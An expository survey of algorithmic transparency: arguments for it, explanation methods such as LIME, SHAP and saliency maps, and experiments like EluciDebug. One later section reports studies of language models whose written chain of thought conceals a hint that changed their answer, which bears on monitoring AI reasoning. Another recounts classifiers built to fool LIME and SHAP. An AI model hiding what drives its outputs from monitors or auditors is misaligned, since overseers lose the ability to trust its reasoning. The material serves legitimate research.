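# Arguments for algorithmic transparency: user control, acceptance, learning and designer oversight

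## What algorithmic transparency is and what is claimed for it

Algorithmic transparency is the practice of showing people how an automated system reaches its outputs, what data it uses and what its objective is. These systems range from spam filters and medical risk scores to the software that orders posts in a social media feed, and they now include language models. Advocates expect four main benefits. Users who can see how a system works should be better able to control it and should accept it more readily. They may also learn from the patterns the system has found in its data. Designers should be able to check whether the system does what they intended.

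*Intelligibility and Accountability* (Bellotti and Edwards, 2001) illustrates the problem using a room that stays too hot although the air conditioning is on. An ordinary thermostat displays its target temperature, so a person who sees a reasonable setting and still feels hot can work out that something has broken. If the occupants cannot find the thermostat, cannot see its setting, or do not know it exists, they lack the information they need to make it work for them, even though the equipment may run just as well from an engineer's point of view.

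Much everyday software resembles the hidden thermostat. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) describes earlier research on Facebook, where most users at one time did not know that their news feed left out some of their friends' posts. Users were surprised, and sometimes angry, when researchers showed them the missing posts.

### What there is to disclose

Schelenz, Segal and Gal (2020), in *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems*, define transparency as a practice of system design that centres on disclosing information to users. They also require that users be able to understand the information and learn from it why and how the system produces an outcome. By this definition, a company that published the source code of its feed to people who cannot read code would achieve very little transparency.

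At a minimum, a company can disclose that it uses an algorithm, which the Facebook users did not know. Schelenz and colleagues include here the duty to tell people that they are communicating with a machine. A company can also disclose the system's inputs, including what data it collects, how it processes them beforehand and what biases they may contain. It can disclose the objective, which is the quantity that designers build or train the system to maximise. The objective may only stand in for what the designers want. For example, the designers of a video service may want satisfied viewers but train the software to maximise viewing time, because time is easier to measure than satisfaction. A company can also describe the system's general logic, such as the factors it uses and their weights, or give the reason for one output, such as why a person received a particular recommendation. An explanation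 is a specific disclosure, in words, numbers or pictures, of why a system gave an output or how it works in general.

Scholars disagree about how much people need to know about an algorithm, and Schelenz and colleagues report two views. Tene and Polonetsky hold that the criteria behind a decision matter more than the dataset. Dahl, who is more sceptical, holds that users can judge whether a system is trustworthy without seeing its inner workings, provided they get key details about how a result came about or hear an expert testify to how the system usually performs.

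Computer scientists worked on this question well before the current generation of machine learning. Bellotti and Edwards, then at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, wrote about "context-aware" systems, which sense things like location, movement and speech and act on what they infer, for example by rerouting a phone call to the office where its recipient is. The right action depends on the person's mood, what she is doing and who is calling. Sensors cannot reliably detect these things, and designers cannot model them all in advance. Bellotti and Edwards therefore argued that the decision has to stay with the person, who can make it only if she knows what the system has inferred and what it is about to do. They said such systems need "intelligibility", meaning that they must be able to represent to their users "what they know, how they know it ...". They were criticizing a software framework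 by Dey, Salber and Abowd that separated applications from the components that did the sensing and inferring. They objected that an application built this way has no access to the reasoning behind its actions and so cannot give users a useful account of it.

Anind Dey, that framework's first author, later did much to make intelligibility precise. *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, a 2009 paper he wrote with Brian Lim, sorts explanations into types by the question a user might ask. The table gives the main types, with invented answers for an email filter.

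| Type | Question | Possible answer from an email filter |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the system give this output? | The message contains "prize" and "claim", two words common in past junk mail. |
| Why not | Why did it not give a different output? | The message has too few of the words that are typical of work mail. |
| What if | What would it do if the input were different? | Without the word "prize", the message would go to the inbox. |
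| Inputs | What information does it use? | The sender, the subject line and the body of the message. |
| Certainty | How sure is it of this output? | The estimated probability of junk is 70%. |
| Model | How does it work in general? | It combines word counts with the share of junk in all past mail. |

Some types of explanation are more useful than others. In an experiment that Lim and Dey ran with Daniel Avrahami, answers to why and why-not questions most improved people's understanding of a context-aware system and their trust in it, while answers to what-if questions added little.

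### Users, designers and outside examiners

Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* that transparency is partly a relation between the party that discloses information and the party that receives it, because the same disclosure can be clear to one reader and useless to another. Disclosing information is not enough if the recipient cannot interpret it.

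Users, and people who are subject to a system's decisions without having chosen to use it, need a plain-language account of what affects them. Designers also need an account, even though they built the system, because a machine-learning system extracts its patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Felzmann and colleagues note that even experts find advanced systems of this kind virtually impossible to trace step by step. They also cite Nick Seaver's observation that there may be no one in the organisations that run these algorithms who clearly has a full explanation of how they work.

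Outside examiners, such as auditors and regulators, neither use nor build the system. They need what Felzmann and colleagues call "inspectability", the ability of a third party to examine a system and establish whether it meets defined standards of decision-making. An examiner often wants to compare thousands of decisions, whereas a rejected loan applicant wants to know the reason for one.

### The four claims and their sources

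Springer and Whittaker, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, set out the four claims in a single paragraph, which they repeat almost word for word in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018). They write that transparency potentially increases users' control over complex algorithmic systems and improves their acceptance of them. It can promote learning and insight from complex data, since people increasingly use such systems for analysis. It can also enable oversight by designers, who may otherwise be unable to tell whether an algorithm is optimising the behaviour they intended or has unintended harmful consequences. Their example of such a consequence is the filter bubble, in which a person sees a narrower range of information because a system selects it by inferred preference. The wording is cautious ("potentially", "can"), and the literature they cite supports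 some of the claims more directly than others.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) is the one paper cited for both control and acceptance. Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug, a prototype that sorts messages into folders and lets people correct the reasons behind its choices. They measured directly how well people understood and controlled it, but their support for acceptance is weaker. Acceptance means willingness to use a system or follow its output, whereas trust is the belief that the system is reliable. To link transparency to acceptance, they mostly point to earlier studies, and their own evidence is a measure of how helpful participants found the prototype.

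For learning, Springer and Whittaker again cite Kulesza and colleagues, along with *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin present a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier with a simpler model. Springer and Whittaker use "learning" to mean gaining insight into complex data by studying what a system has inferred from them. Participants in the EluciDebug experiment learned something narrower, which was how a classifier worked. Evidence for this narrower kind of learning does not establish the wider kind, because a user could understand exactly how an email filter weighs words without learning anything new about the people who wrote the emails.

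They cite two 2016 works on designer oversight. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, concerns fairness in trained predictors, and Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* is a critical essay on what researchers mean by "interpretability". On filter bubbles, they cite Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) and Engin Bozdag's article *Bias in Algorithmic Filtering and Personalization* (2013).

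Springer and Whittaker did not regard the case for algorithmic transparency as settled. In their experiments with the E-meter, a prototype that rates the mood of a person's writing, seeing more detail about how the system worked led some people to think it more accurate and others to think it less accurate.

Other arguments for transparency do not depend on whether it makes users more capable or more satisfied. Schelenz and colleagues argue that people must understand the risks of an algorithmic decision to give meaningful consent, and must understand its cause to judge whether it was fair. According to Felzmann and colleagues, European data protection law gives individuals a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, which they need in order to contest one.

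### From disclosure to benefit

The claims about control, acceptance and learning share a causal chain. Somebody discloses something about a system, and the user forms or revises a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works that she uses to predict what it will do. The mental model changes her actions or attitude, and that change leads to the benefit. In the thermostat case, the display is the disclosure, and the occupant's mental model is that the machine cools the room until it reaches the displayed temperature. Her action is to call a repairer, and the benefit is a cool room.

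People often ignore explanations. Springer and Whittaker cite a study of Google's search suggestions in which users felt that the effort of processing explanations outweighed the benefit. In earlier work, Kulesza and colleagues found that explanations of a system's general model were associated with better mental models, but that most participants rarely attended to them. Kulesza and colleagues also point out that people build mental models even of opaque systems, and that flawed models often lead them to act on false assumptions. According to research that Springer and Whittaker describe, many Facebook users hold "folk theories" of how the feed chooses posts and make concrete plans based on them. A user's reaction to a new explanation is therefore likely to depend on whether it confirms or contradicts a theory she already holds.

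The claims differ in what must happen after the mental model forms. Control requires some means of acting. A person may understand perfectly why her feed is full of cooking videos and still be unable to change it if the service offers no setting or correction that works. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that explanations would frustrate users who could see what was wrong but had no clear way to correct it.

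Acceptance requires only a change of attitude, which makes it easier to produce and harder to interpret. Springer and Whittaker cite an experiment in which people felt more satisfied with their news feed when given placebo controls that had no effect on it. They cite another in which people judged random outputs to be moderately accurate. A rise in acceptance is therefore weak evidence that users understand the system, and it benefits them only if the system is worth following.

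Learning requires more than either, because the explanation must describe the system accurately and the pattern the system has found must also hold in the world. If a medical model predicts well only because of a quirk in one hospital's records, a doctor who studies an accurate explanation of the model will learn about the quirk and may mistake it for a medical fact.

Designer oversight works differently because the person who receives the information can change the system. Users who dislike what they discover can mainly either stop using the system or stay and press for a change, options that Felzmann and colleagues take from Albert Hirschman's theory of exit and voice. A designer who discovers that a system maximises a poor proxy for the intended goal can replace the objective, retrain the system or withdraw it. This benefits even people who have never seen an explanation and would not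 have read one.

Experiments on how ordinary users respond to explanations provide little evidence for or against the claim that transparency helps designers oversee algorithms. Designers also need a different sort of disclosure from users. Springer and Whittaker observe that making a complex algorithm understandable to users may require simplification, which often reduces accuracy. A user who only wants a rough idea of why a film was recommended may lose nothing by this, but the simplification may hide the fault a designer is looking for.

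This route does not guarantee that the designer will act. Schelenz and colleagues warn that personalisation built to maximise the designers' own goals can marginalise users, and a company that builds such a system may learn exactly what it does and be satisfied. Outside examiners matter most in these cases, although they usually cannot change the system themselves. Felzmann and colleagues adopt Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgment and possibly impose consequences. Transparency gives examiners grounds for their questions, but the power to impose consequences must come from another source, such as a law or a contract.

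## Whether an explanation is true of the system

All four arguments for transparency assume that an explanation accurately describes the running system. If it does not, a user may correct a reason that did not contribute to the error, and a designer may approve a faulty system because the explanation left out the fault.

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the system. Kulesza and colleagues distinguish two requirements, soundness and completeness, which an explanation can meet to different degrees. It is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it includes everything the system uses.

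Both requirements make it harder to keep an explanation readable. A designer might explain a model with 10,000 features as though it used only the ten most influential ones for each prediction. Everything on the short list may be true, but the explanation is incomplete because the reader cannot tell what the other 9,990 features contributed, even if together they outweighed the ten. A designer might also describe a neural network as though it were a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer. People can follow a tree, but the explanation is less sound because the network contains no such questions. In earlier research that Kulesza and colleagues cite, people built the best mental models from the most complete explanations. They distrusted the least sound explanations and were less likely to pay attention to them.

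### How explanation methods work

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a lender's model starts at 50 points, adds 2 for each year in the applicant's present job and subtracts 5 for each missed payment. An applicant with six years in the job and two missed payments scores 50 + 12 − 10 = 52. The same weights apply to every applicant, so anyone who has read them knows the whole model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) says the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

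A deep neural network has no such short list of weights, so researchers compute post-hoc explanations for it. One of the most prominent methods is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the complex model on each one. It then fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a linear one with few features, and counts errors more heavily on copies that closely resemble the original. LIME presents the weights of this simple model as the explanation.

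In symbols, f is the complex model, x is the input and g is a candidate simple model. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) falls as the distance D between copy and original grows, and σ sets how fast it falls. L therefore measures how badly g approximates f near x. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, such as the number of features g uses. LIME is thus designed to sacrifice some completeness to keep the explanation short.

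An invented example shows what "local" means. An insurer's model sets a yearly premium, in dollars, at 200 + (age − 45)², so a 25-year-old pays $600. A LIME-style explanation of this price could use the ages 23 to 27, whose premiums are 684, 641, 600, 561 and 524. With σ at one year, these ages have weights of about 0.02, 0.37, 1, 0.37 and 0.02. The line that best fits the weighted premiums is 600.5 − 40 × (age − 25). According to this explanation, each additional year of age lowers the premium by about $40.

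| Age | Premium from the model | Premium from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 600 | 600.5 |
| 26 | 561 | 560.5 |
| 30 | 425 | 400.5 |
| 45 | 200 | −199.5 |
| 65 | 600 | −999.5 |

At 26 the explanation is off by 50 cents. At 65 it gets even the direction wrong, because each additional year then raises the price by about $40 instead of lowering it. The explanation is accurate for drivers of about 25 but not as a general rule. It is enough for a 25-year-old who only wants to know why she pays $600, but if she concludes that her grandmother must pay very little, she has formed a false mental model from a correct explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity.

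LIME can also fail close to the input. If the model's output curves sharply there, no straight line will fit, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the line fits and showing users the estimate. The features used in the explanation may also be unsuitable. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the colour is everywhere. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty of its own, which users should not overlook.

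Shapley values take a different approach. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide joint winnings among players, and Lundberg and Lee use them under the name SHAP to divide a model's output among its features. A feature's share is the average change in output when that feature joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

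Here F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that lacks feature i. Suppose a model offers an applicant with a high income and no debts $12,000 more than the average loan. With only the income as input, it would offer $4,000 more than average, and with only the lack of debts, $2,000 more. Income adds $4,000 if it comes first and $12,000 − $2,000 = $10,000 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, $7,000. The same calculation gives $5,000 for the lack of debts.

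The two shares add up to exactly $12,000. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they prove that only Shapley values satisfy it together with two other requirements, that a missing feature receives no share and that a feature's share does not fall when its contribution rises. An explanation can meet all three requirements and still be incomplete. In the example, $6,000 of the increase arises only because high income and lack of debt occur together, but a reader cannot tell this from the shares of $7,000 and $5,000. Exact computation is also slow, because the number of subsets doubles with every feature and passes a billion at thirty. Practical versions use approximations, many of which assume that the features are independent.

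### Matching the output without matching the computation

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanations must be partly wrong. If an explanation reproduced everything the original model computed, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must differ from the model for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person usually cannot tell that it is wrong.

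Even an explanation that closely matches a system's outputs may be wrong about how the system works, because two models can produce the same outputs from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation of COMPAS could use race even if COMPAS itself does not. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations. Her argument is about what an imitation can show about the original model's workings, and it leaves open whether COMPAS has unequal effects. She proposes calling such imitations "summaries of predictions"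 instead of explanations.

### Tests on image classifiers and risk scores

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a complex model in advance, so researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something that should affect the explanation and checking whether it changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps this way. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classification. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95% accuracy on the training images. These networks could only memorise the labels, and they did no better than chance on new images.

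Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Others, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results. After the researchers had randomised many layers, a viewer could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map, although the pattern of positive and negative contributions no longer correlated with the original. The unchanged maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs neither a trained network nor training data. People who find such a map convincing may only be recognising the object's outline.

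*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result, showing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Its alternative uses pictures of several objects, only one of which determines the label, so the experimenter knows what a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed with these pictures. The 2018 finding is therefore stronger evidence against judging maps by eye than against particular methods. A map that passes may still explain little. Rudin shows a picture of a dog with almost identical maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so the maps showed which parts of the picture the network used but not how it used them.

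These failures were accidental, but a company can also produce a misleading explanation deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender for realistic records. LIME and SHAP mostly query a model with artificial records, which tend to look different from real ones, and the classifiers used a harmless feature for those. The table gives the share of test records for which the harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important feature in the explanation.

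| Data | Real basis of the decision | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When Slack and colleagues used two harmless features, their success rate against it fell to 67% on the COMPAS data and 71% on the crime data. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also matched the original biased ones on only 75% to 91% of test records, while those built to fool LIME matched them on every record.

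The experiment relied on a dishonest designer, so it is not evidence that LIME usually misleads honest designers. The result matters most to auditors and regulators, who may be examining a company with something to hide. They could detect this kind of bias without any explanation by comparing real decisions across groups, because the classifiers stayed biased on real records.

### Reasoning that language models write out

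Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Readers can easily take this text for an explanation. It comes from the same model as the answer, not from a separate imitation such as LIME, but it can still differ from the model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that miscalculated the long side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then used 13 to find the perimeter without correcting the error in the text. A reader who followed the written steps would not have reached the model's answer.

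Researchers measure such gaps by asking a model the same question with and without a planted hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another to an answer key accessed without permission. Across 10,276 cases in which a text hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

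The rate of acknowledgement also depended on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key but only 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of chains of thought contained some acknowledgement, compared with only 28.6% of final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. A user who reads only the answer therefore gets a much less complete account than one who reads the reasoning.

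These percentages depend heavily on the method. When Young classified the same responses with a different procedure, the average rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young adapted the design of a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, but found a rate for DeepSeek-R1 about 36 percentage points higher than theirs. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

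It is also hard to establish that a hint caused an answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected problems that a model first got wrong and then got right after a hint it never mentioned. On a fresh attempt without the hint, the model solved 59% of them, so many of the corrections could have happened by chance. This objection applies less to Young's design, because the hints pointed to wrong answers and the settings suppressed random variation.

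*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer. It measured how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often the model picked the same answer by chance, with no hint present. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points (for two models) to 38 (for GPT-5.5).

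Some of the hints Dhoot and colleagues used were puzzles from which the model had to compute the answer. Emmons and colleagues had argued in 2025 that a model must write out a computation that is too long to complete internally in one step, so its text will show that it used the hint. The results fit this idea. For most models, unmentioned use of the harder hints fell close to the chance rate, and Claude Opus 4.8 often followed them but almost always disclosed it. It is unclear from the test whether the other models were unable to solve the puzzle silently or became less inclined to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out puzzles they could have solved silently, a habit that further training could remove.

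A hint test covers one known influence in an artificial setting. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations of ordinary behaviour by whether they help an observer predict what the model will do when someone edits the prompt. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short program, saying that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. An observer could predict this result from an explanation that attributed the error to the names, but not from one that attributed it to weak arithmetic.

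Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and asked another language model to predict the effect of each edit. It did no better with any of three tools that read a model's internal activity than by reading the conversation alone. One tool describes internal activity in ordinary sentences, but its output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The same kinds of tools have helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a particular quirk, so success in such tests does not guarantee success on behaviour that arises naturally. The team also found many behaviours in reasoning models whose cause was hard to predict even with the chain of thought in view.

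### Models that people can read directly

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. Her main example is a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on the Broward County data were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A judge can see at once that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

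CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. LIME also minimises an error term plus a penalty for complexity, but it applies the penalty to a model that imitates the original, whereas CORELS applies it to the model that makes the decisions. Any accuracy lost through simplification therefore appears in the model's measured performance, and the explanation stays both sound and complete. The model is not necessarily fair, however. Slack and colleagues cite research showing that discrimination can be hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because features that seem innocent may be correlated with race or gender.

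The usual objection is that readable models are not available for every task. Lundberg and Lee observe that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and that even experts struggle to interpret them. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, but her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. When she compared algorithms on a fixed dataset in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, their performance differed by at most 1%. She concedes that readable models take more expertise to build, that finding the best one can be very hard computationally, and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

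Researchers have made some progress towards readable designs for images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, a classifier designed so that people can interpret its decisions patch by patch. Its maps change substantially when the designers randomise its weights. HiT is still much less readable than three rules on a page, because a person can see which patches counted but not everything the network computed from them. The objection is stronger still for language models, because the readable models that Rudin discusses, which are rule lists, scoring systems and classifiers that compare new cases with old ones, cannot write an essay or a program.

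Rudin's argument is therefore best judged task by task. She suggests that anyone who introduces an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate a readable one would be, which would show how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds. Kulesza and colleagues faced this choice when they built EluciDebug, a message sorter. They chose a classifier that uses word counts and folder sizes, partly because they could explain it to users accurately.

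## Controlling a classifier by correcting its explanation

Most email programs let a user correct a wrong prediction but not the reason behind it. If the user moves a colleague's message about hockey into her sports folder, the program may start filing everything from that colleague under sports. Kulesza and colleagues proposed explanatory debugging, in which the program shows the reasons for a prediction and the user changes the model by editing the reasons she thinks are wrong.

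Their example is an engineer, Alice, who wants messages from her colleague Bob to go to "sports" if they mention hockey, to "project" if they concern her group's work, and to a "Bob" folder otherwise. She has too little mail from Bob to train a classifier on this distinction, and by the time she has enough, the hockey season may be over. With explanatory debugging, she could see the words the program associates with each folder, add others she knows are relevant and remove any that aren't.

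The approach has two main principles. The first, explainability, requires the program to explain each prediction as accurately and completely as it can without overwhelming the reader. The second, correctability, requires the program to let users explain their corrections back to it. Users should be able to edit the explanation itself, because people tend to ignore explanations that have no clear use. They should also be able to undo any edit, since some edits will make the predictions worse. The program should always act on feedback. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback to a device that seemed to disregard it. The program should also show even the small effects of an edit, so that users can see that their work matters.

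### How an edit changes the model

EluciDebug, the prototype built on these principles, looks like an email program with two folders. It sorts messages with a naive Bayes classifier, which calculates a score for each folder c and picks the folder with the higher one:

score(c) = Pr(c) × the product of Pr(w | c) over all the words w in the message.

Pr(c) is the share of training messages that are in folder c, and Pr(w | c) is the probability of word w in that folder. The classifier is "naive" because it multiplies these probabilities as though words occurred independently of one another. It estimates the probability of a word as

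Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF).

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words the model uses. The smoothing term p, usually 1, in effect adds imaginary occurrences of the word to the real ones. Without it, a word that had never occurred in a folder would have a probability of zero there, and a single such word in a message would rule the folder out. EluciDebug lets the user set p by dragging a bar on a chart of important words.

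Suppose the model uses 10 words, which occur 20 times in total in each folder's training messages. The word "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs three times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball messages. If every p is 1, the word's probability is (1 + 3) / (10 + 20) = 4/30 in hockey and (1 + 0) / (10 + 20) = 1/30 in baseball, so it is four times as probable in hockey. If the folders are the same size, a message that contains "Stanley" once and none of the other nine words has an 80% probability of being about hockey.

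Now the user drags the hockey bar for "Stanley" up until its p is 5. The sum of p for hockey rises from 10 to 14, so the word's probability for hockey becomes (5 + 3) / (14 + 20) = 8/34. The ratio becomes about 7, and the probability that the message is about hockey rises to about 88%.

The edit also affects words whose bars nobody changed. A word that occurred twice in each folder had a probability of 3/30 in both, so it favoured neither. Its probability in hockey is now 3/34, so it counts slightly towards baseball.

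A fixed p would have less effect as the training data grew. In the example, the edit raised the probability of "Stanley" in hockey by 76%. With ten times as many occurrences of every word, the same edit would raise it by only 11%. EluciDebug therefore increases p in proportion to the word counts, in this case from 5 to 50, which keeps the probability at 8/34.

For each message, the program displays a cloud of the words that influenced the prediction, with larger type for stronger evidence, and a bar graph of the number of messages in each folder. Green and red arrows show what rose or fell after the latest edit, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder changed. The model starts with only the ten most informative words, partly to keep the chart readable. In offline tests, Kulesza and colleagues found that using up to 50 words did not improve accuracy.

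### The EluciDebug experiment

To test the approach, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing and could improve it only by labelling messages with the right folder. The messages came from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball, topics that share words such as "player" and "team". The classifier started with 10 training messages, five per topic, and another 1,185 were unlabelled. Participants had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible.

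The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of messages placed in a folder that belong there, and recall is the share of messages belonging there that the classifier finds. EluciDebug users reached an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the control group, although they labelled an average of only 47 messages and the control group labelled 182. They also added an average of 34.5 words to the classifier, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. An action by an EluciDebug user improved the classifier about twice as much as an action by a control group user.

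A second analysis gave the opposite result. Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on the messages each participant had labelled, this time using every word in those messages and ignoring the participants' edits.

| Words in the model | F1, EluciDebug users | F1, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Short list, as used in the experiment | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| All words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

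The control group saw no explanation but produced the most accurate classifiers in the experiment, because they had almost four times as many labelled messages. When the researchers compared classifiers after equal numbers of actions, the control group's were never more accurate. Even for EluciDebug users, though, classifiers that used only their labels and the full vocabulary did slightly better than those that used the short word list they had edited by hand.

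The editing tools also seem to have discouraged labelling. Three EluciDebug users labelled nothing, whereas everyone in the control group labelled at least 56 messages. Kulesza and colleagues suggest combining word editing with labelling where labelling is quick. Word editing is most useful to someone like Alice, who has few messages to label and wants a distinction that her mail does not yet show.

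The experiment is weaker evidence for transparency itself. EluciDebug users had both explanations and a new means of correction, which the control group lacked, so the study cannot separate their effects. Some of the advantage may have come from telling the program that "goalie" means hockey, which requires no knowledge of how the classifier works. Control participants complained about both gaps. Several wanted to know what the predictions were based on, and one wanted a way to highlight key words. To separate the effects, researchers would need one group that could edit words without seeing explanations and another that saw explanations but could only label messages.

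### Does better understanding give more control?

Explanations are supposed to improve control by improving the user's mental model. After the main task, Kulesza and colleagues showed participants three training messages about swimming and tennis, then asked how the classifier would sort 12 new messages and why. EluciDebug users scored an average of 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the control group's 10.4.

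Most of the gap came from words that had no obvious link to either topic but happened to occur in the training messages. EluciDebug users scored 6.8 out of 8 on these and the control group 2.8. Both groups did badly on the influence of folder size, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, although EluciDebug had displayed it for every message. The EluciDebug group could also consult a chart of important words during the test, so its higher score partly reflects reading the chart rather than knowledge gained from using the program.

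The researchers graded only participants' reasons, not their predictions, because a participant could guess the right folder. However, someone who can describe a system well may not predict it well. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) asked 69 people to watch AI players in a variant of tic-tac-toe. Those who saw redesigned explanations scored higher on understanding how the AI worked, but the redesign seems to have made them worse at predicting its next move.

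In the EluciDebug experiment, people with better mental models tended to have more accurate classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). It was also calculated across both groups together, and EluciDebug users scored higher on both measures, so their better tools could have produced the correlation even if understanding had no effect.

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment that tested understanding more directly. The researchers built AuPair, an internet radio service that users could steer by rating songs, calling a song too mellow, or telling a station to prefer or avoid terms such as "garage rock". All 62 participants had the same controls and basic tutorial. Thirty also had a 15-minute lesson on how the recommender worked, including how it measured the similarity of artists and where its descriptive terms came from. Participants then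 used AuPair on their own over the next five days.

The group that had the lesson did better on a comprehension test than the untaught group, both at the start and five days later. With use alone, the untaught group became more confident that it understood the recommender, but its test scores did not improve significantly.

Better understanding did not clearly lead to better results. The taught group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists. The soundness of participants' mental models did not predict their satisfaction or whether they felt that adjusting the recommender was worth the effort. Participants whose mental models improved more during the study were more likely to feel that it was, but this improvement explained only 7% of the variation between participants. Both measures are subjective, because there is no objectively correct playlist, and AuPair's limited music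 library may have disappointed some participants however well they adjusted the recommender.

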